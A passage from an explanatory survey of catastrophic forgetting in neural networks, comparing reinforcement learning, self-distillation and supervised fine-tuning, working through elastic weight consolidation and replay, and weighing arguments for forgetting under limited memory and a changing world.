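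Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared GRPO with SDPO, a self-distillation method, by training models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a fixed teacher, SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56% in mathematics while GRPO reached 45%. After all four tasks, its mathematics score had dropped to 34%, close to the original model's 33%. Its tool use score was 10%, down from 49% before any training. When the teacher was instead gradually updated towards the student, SDPO's scores fell to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

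Both methods trained the model on its own outputs, so on-policy data alone can't prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to the targets. In the example with answers A and B, a teacher given a solution in the style of B will favour B, even though A is equally correct. They prove that training on such a teacher's targets generally moves the student further from the original model than is necessary for the same success rate. Using the two-mode theory, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan similarly find that a related form of self-distillation retains old behaviour only if the teacher's demonstrations support that behaviour strongly enough.

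SDPO did the most damage on tests at an intermediate distance from the training data, as in the earlier experiments on similar image tasks. The stability of the teacher also mattered. On a mathematics competition test, training with the drifting teacher led to a score of 34%. Updating the teacher only every ten steps and keeping it fixed in between raised the score to 55%, with about the same total change.

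### Robots that learn one task after another

The most favourable results for reinforcement learning come from robotics. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The models learned simulated tasks one after another by GRPO, without data from earlier tasks or any special protection against forgetting.

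They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains an addition made of two thin matrices:

new matrix = *W* + *BA*

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an addition of rank 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Average forgetting stayed at or below 1 percentage point on three sets of tasks. In the set where tasks differ in object layout, success rose from 57% to 81%, compared with 86% for joint training. Success on tasks the model had never trained on rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights, reached only 66% on the training tasks because it limited learning. Forgetting also remained low in a series of 30 tasks, after changes to the task order, cameras and lighting, and in two other robot models.

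Hu and colleagues then removed one part of the recipe at a time.

| Set-up | Final success | Change from the start | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2% | +24.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | −27.0 | 78.7 |
| Network with 12 million parameters | 13.1% | −53.7 | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | −49.6 | 40.9 |

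The small network's forgetting score understates the damage, which is clearer from its final success. The score measures how far success on each task drops from its level right after training on that task, and this network learned the new tasks so badly that it had little to forget.

To explain the effect of size, Hu and colleagues estimated how strongly the loss on the old task curves in the direction of the new task's gradient, on a scale from 0 to 1. They got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one, so a step of the same length would raise the old task's loss more in the small model.

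The benefit of LoRA doesn't seem to come from low rank alone. At rank 512, LoRA changed the weights in about as many independent directions as full training did, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that full training alters a few layers far more than others. Full training's changes were also about ten times as large by one measure of total size, so repeating the test with a lower learning rate would be useful.

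Reinforcement learning also gives a robot little information to store. A success or failure carries at most one bit, so 50,000 attempts supply at most 50,000 bits, while the LoRA matrices contained about 100 million parameters. A demonstration supplies more information because it gives a target for every movement. This difference could help explain why small updates were enough for reinforcement learning, but not why supervised fine-tuning caused so much forgetting.

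### Separating the data from the learning rate

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of on-policy data. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) isolated it by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Either the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy) generated the text, and the loss was either the forward or the reverse KL between their next-token probabilities. They tested all four combinations at two learning rates.

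At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points in any combination. At a rate five times higher, they dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text mattered much less, and in a finer comparison over several learning rates, the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting. With the forward KL, the students also learned almost as much at the lower rate as at the higher one. On-policy text helped the students with harder versions of the arithmetic puzzles.

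This is strong evidence that on-policy data isn't always needed to avoid forgetting. But the teachers came from the same model family as the students and provided full probabilities for every token. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains on a single written answer, often from a very different model. Chen and colleagues found that a low learning rate reduced forgetting with such data too, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

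Another of their results is hard to explain by the choice of answers alone. They had the original model answer the training questions, kept only its correct answers and fine-tuned it on those. Shenfeld and colleagues' argument implies that these answers come from the correct distribution closest to the original model's, so training on them should cause very little forgetting, but it caused much more than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. The high learning rate is a likely reason. Repeated training on a fixed sample can also make the model fit those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and required less computation than generating them at every step.

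Differences in learning rate may distort some of the other comparisons. Cheng and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001 for reinforcement learning and a rate fifty times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference comes from the method. In *RL's Razor*, the ranges for the two methods overlapped and started at the same value, so the learning rate is a less likely explanation for the gap between them.

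*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) shows that training settings alone can change how much a model forgets. Under mild supervised fine-tuning, a model with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 45% to 51% on school mathematics, with no average loss on two other tests. With a high learning rate and five passes through the data, its mathematics score fell to 42% and it lost about 6 points on the other tests. A student model that learned from this damaged model, using text the student had written, scored higher than its teacher on all three tests. The student's text differed from the original model's about as much as the teacher's did, though Nie measured this difference by word use, not KL divergence.

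These studies support the claim that reinforcement learning, with the settings developers commonly use, usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, but they don't show that it prevents forgetting. The difference held even in the series of tasks where Luo and colleagues found substantial forgetting. On-policy data can help reduce forgetting, but it isn't sufficient, as the collapse of SDPO shows, and careful supervised training can reduce it without such data. The results fit best if forgetting depends on how far the training answers pull the model from what it would already do and on how large the training steps are.

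KL divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign of forgetting when comparing versions of one model on one task, since measuring it requires no old data. It hasn't been shown to work across different models and tasks, so developers still need to test old abilities directly. The low forgetting in robotics may depend on how similar the tasks were, as all of them used the same kinds of images and arm movements. None of these comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so the size of the advantage in the largest models is unknown.

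## The case for treating forgetting as a defect, and the price of preventing it

Ranking training methods by how little they forget assumes that forgetting is a defect. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Someone still needs the old knowledge.
2. Regaining it would be costly.
3. The network could have kept it at a reasonable price.

Each premise can be true of one skill and false of another, even within the same network.

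### Is the old knowledge still needed?

In industry, new products often join the old ones instead of replacing them. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies such a case at Bosch, where models help decide when machines need maintenance. The data cover 25 product configurations over five years. The models must learn each new configuration while older ones remain in operation, and the machines generate too much sensor data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain on it repeatedly.

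Feuerriegel compared continual learning methods, which aim to learn from changing data without losing earlier skills, with ordinary fine-tuning and several other approaches. The continual learning methods made better predictions and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives.

Forgetting can't account for the whole difference. The alternatives included training a separate model for each configuration, and these models did worse too, even though they can't forget. This is probably because none of them could learn from the data on other configurations.

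Even partial forgetting can matter. In *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026), a network learned to monitor a boiler and then two other systems. Its F1 score on the boiler, which falls with both missed detections and false alarms, dropped from 1.000 to 0.821, although the boiler still needed monitoring. Fine-tuning can also erode a language model's safety training, which the model still needs whatever the new task is.

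### What would it cost to regain?

Regaining old knowledge takes the most computation when the whole model must be retrained. *TiC-LM* (2025) compares language models retrained from scratch every two years with models that continued training as new web text arrived, over 114 time steps. With some replay of old text and a suitable learning-rate schedule, the continually trained models predicted text from all periods nearly as well as the retrained ones, and training them took 2.6 times less computation.

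Single facts take much less training to relearn. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a model needed about four training steps to learn a fact it had never seen, and about 0.7 fewer steps (18%) to relearn one it had lost. Forgetting therefore wasted most of the original training, though that training was very short. In the model that Zheng and colleagues trained on invented people, practice on questions about other people restored the old facts without the model seeing them again.

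Even when relearning is easy, somebody has to notice the loss first. *CFA* (2026) examined 68 reinforcement learning runs and found 20 in which the average score fell by less than 5%, or even rose, while the score on the worst benchmark fell by more than 20%. A developer who checked only the average wouldn't know the model needed repair. Relearning may also require the old data. If Bosch has deleted the readings from an old configuration, it has to collect new ones before a model can relearn what they contained.

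### Could the network have kept it?

The 6-million-parameter model that couldn't learn both English and Spanish well, even in joint training, had to lose something.

Larger models often have room for both old and new knowledge. *SuRe* (2025) reports preliminary results for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on two series of tasks.

| Training | Average accuracy, standard series | Average accuracy, longer series |
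|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Sequential with replay | 65.8% | 50.5% |
| Sequential with replay of surprising examples | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Joint | 76.0% | 69.1% |

The model could have kept nearly everything it lost, but the developer would have had to store old examples and use computation to replay them. Other methods don't require stored examples but have other drawbacks.

### Elastic weight consolidation

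*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which preserves performance on an old task without replaying its data. A large network can usually solve a task equally well with many different weight settings, so some solution to a new task B probably lies close to the solution already found for task A. EWC searches for that nearby solution.

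The method starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of the weights θ in light of the data. If the data consist of two independent parts, A and B, then

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The left side describes how well the weights fit all the data together. On the right, log p(B | θ) is the negative of the loss on B, and log p(B) doesn't depend on the weights. The remaining term, log p(θ | A), contains everything that A's data imply about the weights, so anyone who could calculate it exactly could delete A's data and still find the joint solution.

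For a neural network the exact calculation is out of reach, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation. It replaces p(θ | A) with a bell curve centred on θ\*, the weights at the end of training on A. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which gives

−log p(θ | A) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ\*)ᵀ F (θ − θ\*)

This is the earlier formula for forgetting near a minimum, ½ ΔᵀHΔ, with the Fisher information matrix F in place of the Hessian H. The two matrices are about equal near a good minimum, and F is easier to compute because it needs only first derivatives.

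The entry of F for weights *i* and *j* is the average product of the slopes of log p(*y* | *x*) with respect to each weight. The average is over the old inputs *x* and over answers *y* drawn from the model's own predictions. On the diagonal, *i* and *j* are the same weight, so the entry Fᵢ is an average squared slope. It is large if a small change in that weight would change the model's predictions a lot.

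A network with a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries in F. EWC keeps only the billion on the diagonal and sets the others to zero. Training on B then minimises

loss on B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²

The number λ sets the importance of A relative to B, and researchers usually choose it by trial. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that mattered more to A.

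### EWC with two weights

In the two-weight example, ordinary training on task B (input (1,0), target 0) moves the weights from (1,1) to (0,1). The network then has an error of 1 on task A (input (1,1), target 2).

For a model that predicts a bell curve with a variance of one around its answer, all four entries of A's Fisher matrix are 1. The diagonal values are therefore (1,1), and with λ = 1 EWC minimises

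½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The first term is the loss on B, which pulls the first weight towards 0. The penalty pulls it towards 1 equally strongly, so it stops at 0.5. The second weight stays at 1 because nothing pulls it away. At (0.5, 1), the model outputs 1.5 on A instead of 2, and 0.5 on B instead of 0. Its error is therefore 0.5 on each task.

Changing λ doesn't remove this error. For any λ, the first weight ends at λ/(1 + λ), which leaves errors of 1/(1 + λ) on A and λ/(1 + λ) on B that add up to 1. With λ = 9, for instance, the model is off by 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B.

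If the penalty also includes the off-diagonal entries, it becomes ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The sum of this penalty and the loss on B is zero at (0,2), which solves both tasks. Gradient descent reaches that point for any positive λ, because the penalty now pushes the second weight up to compensate as the first weight falls.

The diagonal approximation discards information about how weights interact, so it penalizes each weight's change as if the others had stayed fixed.

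| Change in the weights from (1,1) | Actual rise in the loss on A | Diagonal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

The penalty is right when only one weight moves. It discourages the harmless move to (0,2) and undercharges for the most damaging one.

Some methods recover part of the missing information without storing the full matrix. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a rank-1 approximation for diffusion models, a common type of image generator. Like the diagonal, a rank-1 matrix needs only one stored number *g*ᵢ per weight, but it also covers pairs of weights, with *g*ᵢ × *g*ⱼ as the entry for weights *i* and *j*. In the two-weight example, *g* = (1,1) reproduces A's Fisher matrix exactly. A task with many different examples usually has a more complicated matrix, so a rank-1 approximation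 would miss some of the directions that matter.

### EWC in practice

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of tasks made from the MNIST digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. With EWC, the network learned the whole series with only a modest rise in errors.

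"Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks" also describes an agent that trained on ten Atari games, returning to each one repeatedly. A total score of 10 meant at least human level on every game. The agent's total stayed below 1 without EWC, but with EWC it learned to play several games. Besides the EWC penalty, the agent had a few weights specific to each game and a short-term store of recent play for each game it recognised.

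How well EWC works depends on how the Fisher values are calculated. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, split the CIFAR-10 photographs into five tasks of two classes each and told the network which task each image belonged to. Average accuracy was 69.5% without EWC and 84.9% with exactly calculated diagonal values. Popular software libraries save time by summing each batch's gradients before squaring them, but opposite gradients can then cancel out, and this method gave 83.4%. Exact values from only 500 old examples gave 84.6% and lengthened training by about 7%, compared with 55% when the calculation used all the old data.

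EWC therefore requires little computation. It stores a copy of the old weights and one Fisher value per weight. The penalties from several tasks can be merged into one, so memory use need not grow with each task, and some versions let the older penalties fade. EWC does not require keeping old examples, which helps with privacy, although the weights may still contain memorised data.

EWC doesn't guarantee that a network will keep its performance on an old task. Its quadratic penalty approximates the old loss only near θ\*, and the diagonal version can be wrong even there. If the penalties don't fade, they add up, so the weights become harder to change and the network has less capacity for later tasks.

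### Replaying stored data

Replay measures the loss on the old task using old examples, so it doesn't need to estimate which weights matter. If a developer stores all the old data and trains on it together with the new data for long enough, replay becomes joint training. With a smaller store, training can keep the loss low on the stored examples, but whether this protects the rest of the old task depends on how well those examples represent it.

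*Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) shows how the benefit of replay grows with the size of the store. Its networks learned to predict the airflow around one set of car designs, then adapted to 31 new cases. The table shows how much replay reduced their errors on held-out designs of the old kind, compared with adapting without replay.

| Share of old training cases stored | Reduction in error |
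|---|---|
| 10% | 16% to 21% |
| 50% | 30% to 35% |
| 100% | 36% to 42% |

The first tenth of the data brought almost half of the full benefit. Choosing varied cases instead of random ones improved the result by only one or two percentage points, and the number of cases mattered more. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a small share of old data can be enough because learning something usually takes more training than retaining it.

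The main burden of replay is often computation. If half of each batch consists of old examples, a network needs twice as many batches to see the same amount of new data. Storage can be almost free by comparison. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) calculate that storing CLEAR, a large image collection for continual learning research, costs at most 6 cents a month, while one training run on it costs around $100. Bosch's sensor data are an exception.

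Privacy can rule out replaying stored training data even when storage is cheap, because the developer may have no right to keep people's records after the first round of training. Having the model generate its own replay text avoids storing those records, but a model that has memorised private passages may reproduce them.

### Freezing old weights and adding new ones

Freezing every weight that an old task uses offers the strongest guarantee against forgetting, because the network's answers on that task stay exactly the same. But in a network of fixed size, each frozen weight leaves one fewer to train on later tasks, and eventually none are left.

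Adding new weights for each task avoids this limit, and the additions can be small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, storing separate rank-32 LoRA weights for each task would double the memory only after 64 tasks.

The guarantee also depends on using the right weights for each input. This is easy if the task is known, but otherwise the system has to infer the task or try several sets of weights. *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) compares methods that train one shared pool of added weights with methods that keep a separate set for each domain. The test used DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles. Right after learning each style, the two groups had similar accuracy. CODA-Prompt, which uses a shared pool, averaged 71.3%, and SOYO, which keeps separate sets, averaged 71.0%. After the last style, none of the six shared-pool methods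 averaged more than 50.6%. CODA-Prompt's accuracy on quick line drawings fell from 68% to 21%.

Separate sets of weights can be slow to use, however. SOYO's published program runs the main network once per domain for every test image, and another method, EASE, passes each image through all six sets of added weights. The computation per image therefore grows with the number of domains the system has learned.

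*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that storing each task's weights unchanged prevents forgetting but also stops later tasks from improving performance on earlier ones. This was not a disadvantage in its experiments, because the two methods that could have improved on old tasks got worse at them instead.

The table compares the three approaches.

| Method | Guarantee for old tasks | Memory and privacy | Computation | Room for new tasks |
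|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | None | Old weights and one Fisher value per weight; no old examples | Little extra | Shrinks as penalties add up |
| Stored replay | None beyond the stored examples, and only if training fits them | Old examples, which may be private | Grows with the share of old data | Limited by the network's capacity |
| Frozen weights with additions | Same answers, if the system picks the right weights | New weights for each task; no old examples | May grow with each task when in use | As much as the developer is willing to add |

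### Recent comparisons

Replay did better than EWC in two recent engineering studies. In the plant-monitoring experiment, EWC reduced average forgetting only from 0.139 to 0.135, while replay reached the best average F1 score of the methods discussed, 0.957. *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025) tested networks that predict numerical properties of engineering designs. On one of its benchmarks, EWC trained fastest but forgot at least as much as ordinary sequential training, while replay had the lowest errors throughout.

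The benefit of replaying old data varies widely, even for the same model. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Mixing in a fixed share of old data raised the average score by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Their method, which replays old data at growing intervals and favours examples the model is likely to forget, raised it by 1.9 to 2.4 points.

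One of the three models was Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 43 points from replay on the standard series in *SuRe*, so the difference must come from the tasks and the training. Lu and colleagues' last two tasks were both mathematics, so learning one may have done little harm to performance on the other. On the tasks in *SuRe*, the model scored only 1% before any fine-tuning, and much of what it learned and then lost may have been the required answer format.

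### When a low forgetting score hides poor learning

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's separate small networks forgot nothing but had learned little. Synaptic intelligence, a penalty similar to EWC that estimates each weight's importance during training, had a similar problem in the plant-monitoring study. It cut average forgetting to almost zero (0.005), but its F1 score was only 0.795 on the third system and averaged 0.906 over all three, well below replay's 0.957.

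Forgetting scores can be even more misleading when a method has learned almost nothing. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested programs for finding defects in products. One of them, IUF, had a forgetting score of −0.066, meaning it improved on old tasks as it learned new ones, yet it was barely better than chance at finding defects. Another scored zero because its main network was kept fixed.

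Forgetting is therefore the wrong measure for ranking methods in a benchmark. One alternative is to give each method the same resources and judge it by its final accuracy on all tasks, old and new. Benchmarks should also report the accuracy on each task.

Prabhu and colleagues ran such a comparison with a fixed amount of computation but no limit on storage, because storage is much cheaper. Most benchmarks instead limit how many old examples a method may store but not how long it may train. In one test, a network already trained on 1.2 million photographs received another 1.2 million in 20 instalments. After each instalment it could train on at most 600,000 images, between a quarter and a half of everything stored so far.

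The simplest method spent this whole computing budget on images drawn at random from the old and new data together. None of the more elaborate methods beat it, including cleverer ways of choosing old images, penalties for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of the network, and corrections to the output layer. The gap widened as the budget shrank, since steps such as running the earlier copy use computation that could have gone into training on more images. Training only a small part of the network did about as well as the simple method, but only if the network had strong pretraining.

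This result covers image networks whose developers can store all their data. It doesn't show that random replay would be best at Bosch, where there is too much sensor data to keep. A fair comparison there would have to limit how much old data each method could store and count the cost of missed faults on every configuration still in operation.

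## The case for forgetting when memory is limited and the world changes

Forgetting can be useful when old knowledge is no longer needed or when keeping it would sacrifice too much else. The first can happen when the world changes, because old evidence becomes a worse guide to the present. The second can happen when memory is too small to store something new without losing something old. These are separate arguments for forgetting. A learner with unlimited memory still has to discount stale evidence when the world changes, and a learner with a small memory can run out of room even if the world never changes.

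### Discounting old evidence

Suppose a quantity follows a random walk, changing at each step by a random amount with variance 1. After each change, a sensor measures it with an error of variance 2. The task is to estimate the current value.

After many steps, the best estimate has an error variance of 1. The next drift raises this to 2, which is also the variance of the new reading. The old estimate and the new reading are now equally reliable, so the best update moves halfway from one to the other:

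new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (observation − old estimate)

Averaging two independent values of variance 2 gives an estimate of variance 1, and the cycle repeats. The latest observation has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on. For other amounts of drift, the best steady step size α satisfies

α² / (1 − α) = drift variance / noise variance

If the drift variance were a hundred times smaller, α would be about 0.07, and old observations would lose their influence much more slowly. With no drift, the best estimate is the simple average of all observations, however old.

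| Estimate | Error variance with drift | Error variance without drift |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 2 | 2 |
| Halfway update | 1 | 0.67 |
| Equal average of the last 10 | 3.05 | 0.2 |
| Equal average of the last 100 | 32.9 | 0.02 |

An equal average of 100 observations is far less accurate than the latest observation alone when the quantity being estimated drifts. If the quantity stays constant, the average has a mean squared error about 33 times lower than an update that moves the estimate halfway to each new observation. The halfway update stops improving because it keeps reducing the weight of older observations that are still valid.

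Gradient descent with a constant learning rate discounts older observations in the same way. If a model's only weight is its prediction of the next observation and its loss is half the squared error, a learning rate of ½ moves the prediction halfway to each new observation. But the right discount differs from fact to fact, and ordinary training has no way to set it separately for each one.

For a learner that knows the drift and noise variances, this discounting is exact Bayesian updating, so it is not forgetting under the self-consistency definition of Sanati and colleagues. We can check this with the random walk. The learner's prediction for the observation after next has a variance of 5: 1 from the current estimate, 2 from two steps of drift and 2 from sensor noise. If the learner first simulates the next observation from its own predictions and updates on it, the variance of its new prediction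 is 4, and the centre of that prediction shifts by a random amount with variance 1. These add up to 5, so the prediction averaged over simulated observations is the same as before.

The learner would still do badly on a test that asked for the value a hundred steps ago.

How well discounting by age alone works also depends on the kind of change. It suits a random walk, which has no tendency to return to any particular old value. But electricity prices follow the seasons, so last winter's prices may be a better guide to this winter than last summer's, although they are older.

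### Counting only the losses that matter later

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) argue in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that limited memory can justify forgetting. They judge a learner by its average reward over an endless run, with a limit on computation at each step. By this measure, old knowledge has value only if it raises later rewards, so losing information that will never matter again is not "catastrophic". Losing something the learner will need can also be acceptable, provided it relearns quickly. Their example is a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and relearns it for a year-long project.

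To measure the cost of a limited memory, they define the learner's state as everything it carries from one step to the next, including its weights and any stored examples. The error is the KL divergence between the best prediction from the complete history and the best prediction from the state alone. They prove that this error has two parts:

error = forgetting + implasticity

Forgetting is useful information that was in the old state but is missing from both the new state and the latest observation. Implasticity is useful information that is in the latest observation but missing from the new state. Information is useful if it would improve a future prediction. Neither term covers information that later observations supply in time for that prediction.

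Suppose a memory can hold only one bit, and it contains the result of coin toss A when the result of toss B arrives. One question will follow, with a 20% chance of being about A and an 80% chance of being about B. Replacing A with B is better, because it causes 0.2 bits of forgetting and no implasticity, while keeping A causes no forgetting but 0.8 bits of implasticity. If nobody were ever going to ask about A, replacing it would do no harm, but a test on old tasks would still show a complete loss.

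Kumar and colleagues illustrated the difference between these standards with images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels and labels differently for each task. Every second task was the same one, and the others appeared only once. They scored each network on its accuracy on each new batch of images as it arrived. One network could replay examples from a store of up to a million, another from a store of only 1,000. The network with the smaller store forgot the one-off tasks much faster, but the two had similar scores.

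A third network restarted with random weights and an empty store at each new task. When each task lasted 2,000 steps, it scored lower than a network that trained continuously, but when each lasted 20,000, the gap was small because relearning took up little of the time. The scrambling left the tasks with almost nothing in common, which favours forgetting. Real tasks often share something, so forgetting an old one may slow the learning of the next.

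### A drifting signal in a small memory

One of Kumar and colleagues' examples combines drift with limited memory. A hidden signal follows the rule

new signal = η × old signal + random change

The signal drifts more slowly as η gets closer to 1. The learner stores a single number and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each noisy observation.

If the stored number has unlimited precision, forgetting is zero for any α below 1. The new number and the latest observation are enough to calculate the old number:

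old number = (new number − α × observation) / (1 − α)

For example, if α is ½, the observation is 5 and the new number is 4, the old number must have been 3. So discounting is not forgetting by this measure either.

A real memory has to round the number, which destroys some information. Kumar and colleagues model the rounding as random noise, just strong enough to keep the stored information within a fixed capacity, such as 2.9 bits. As α increases, forgetting rises over most of the range while implasticity falls. The best α is an intermediate value, and it is lower when the signal drifts more slowly.

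They also prove that in this example the best α is the same for any capacity, even an unlimited one, so a smaller memory is no reason to put more weight on recent observations. The drift and the observation noise determine how fast to discount old evidence, and the capacity determines only how much error remains.

The result covers a learner that stores one number about one signal, so it doesn't address how to choose between different things to store. The result also depends on how memory is limited. If the rounding noise has a fixed strength instead of adjusting to a fixed capacity, the best α rises with the noise.

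### Forgetting in a world that never changes

Limited memory can make constant forgetting the best policy even if the process generating the data never changes. Kumar and colleagues describe a series of bits in which each bit differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability *p*. A learner with enough memory can estimate *p* ever more precisely and eventually has nothing more to learn. A learner with one bit of memory can't store such an estimate. Its best policy is to remember only the latest bit and use what it knew about *p* at the start to guess whether the next bit will be different.

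Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. The average is 0.4, so the one-bit learner always predicts no change and is right 60% of the time on average. A learner that has worked out *p* is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, or 80% on average. The one-bit learner replaces its whole memory at every step, so its average accuracy stays at 60%.

The seasonal electricity prices are a more realistic case. A large network can learn the summer and winter patterns and keep both, but a network too small for both does best to relearn each pattern when its season arrives, even though the patterns never change.

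In the digit experiments, Kumar and colleagues also reduced the width of the hidden layers from 1,000 units to as few as 10. Resetting did better as the networks got narrower, and in very narrow networks it beat continuous training. Forgetting may have helped by freeing scarce memory. But the narrowest network also lost plasticity when it trained without resets, and a reset restores plasticity too, so the experiment can't separate the two benefits.

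### The big world hypothesis

Under the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024, the world is far more complex than any agent that learns about it. The agent therefore can't store the best fixed solution and has to keep updating an approximate one. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes the same situation as a small agent in a big world.

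Building larger models may not close the gap, because more computing power also lets an agent perceive the world in more detail. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point and contrasts the hypothesis with a rival, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, under which different models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that representation is compact enough to fit in a model's weights, the model has much less need to choose what to forget.

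Each view seems right about a different kind of knowledge. A few laws of physics summarise a vast number of observations, so learning them saves memory. But a model has to store each of a billion people's birth dates separately, because no law predicts them.

Most studies of limited agents impose the limit by hand, for instance by restricting the size of the network or its store of examples. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and reduce the benefit of larger models. They instead treat the agent as part of the world it learns about. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells whose simple rules can carry out any computation. An agent in it would occupy a finite group of cells, so the world would be larger than the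 agent no matter how large the agent was.

But an agent in a world larger than itself may not need to know more than it can store. In Lewandowski and colleagues' setting, an agent that stops learning does worse because the objective rewards it for continually learning to predict its own new behaviour. An agent with a narrower goal, such as reading handwritten postcodes, might learn all it needs and stop.

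The big world hypothesis supports giving up less useful knowledge to make room for more useful knowledge. It does not justify catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses knowledge whether or not it is useful. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton describes catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method that regularly resets little-used units.

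### What it would take to forget nothing

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what a learner would need to avoid forgetting altogether. They call a learner optimal if, after each task, its weights still meet a chosen standard on every task so far, such as an average error below some limit. Each task has a solution set, made up of all the weights that meet the standard on it, so an optimal learner's weights must always lie where the solution sets of all the tasks so far overlap.

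They prove that such a learner generally needs a perfect memory, which means it must be able to reconstruct the solutions that still work for all past tasks, or at least one from each group of solutions that would do equally well on any task. It doesn't mean storing every example.

The earlier model with two weights shows why. Any two weights that add up to 2 solve task A, so the solutions form a line, and gradient descent settles on (1,1). If the next task requires a first weight of 0, only (0,2) solves both tasks, and if it requires 3, only (3,−1) does. Any point on the line could turn out to be the only one that still works, so a learner that must never forget has to remember the whole line. One equation is enough to store this line, but the solutions of a neural network form a much more complicated set.

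The proof assumes that for each remaining solution, some series of future tasks could single it out. If the range of future tasks is narrower, the learner needs less memory.

Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the solution sets can take certain shapes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP, and nobody has found such a method. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that their result applies even to linear models with a limit on the error for each example. This is doubtful, because each limit amounts to two linear inequalities, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy a stored list of linear inequalities in polynomial time.

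The problem is computationally hard for neural networks, but not only because of the order of the tasks. Blum and Rivest proved around 1990 that deciding whether a network of just three threshold units can fit a given dataset is NP-complete, even with all the data available at once. The memory result is therefore more relevant to forgetting than the computational result.

Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that replay should work better than penalties such as elastic weight consolidation, because stored examples approximate a perfect memory. One could equally conclude that if a perfect memory is too large, a learner should keep what it is most likely to need rather than try to protect every old task against every possible future.

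### A network that loses all its memories at once

The clearest case for forgetting in a full memory comes from the Hopfield network, a model of memory from 1982. It has *N* units, each with the value +1 or −1, and a weight between every pair. A memory is a pattern of values across the units. To store one, the learning rule adds 1/*N* to the weight between two units if their values in the pattern match and subtracts 1/*N* if they differ. For recall, the network starts from a damaged copy of the pattern. Each unit in turn multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between them, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. If recall works, the units settle into the stored pattern or one very close to it.

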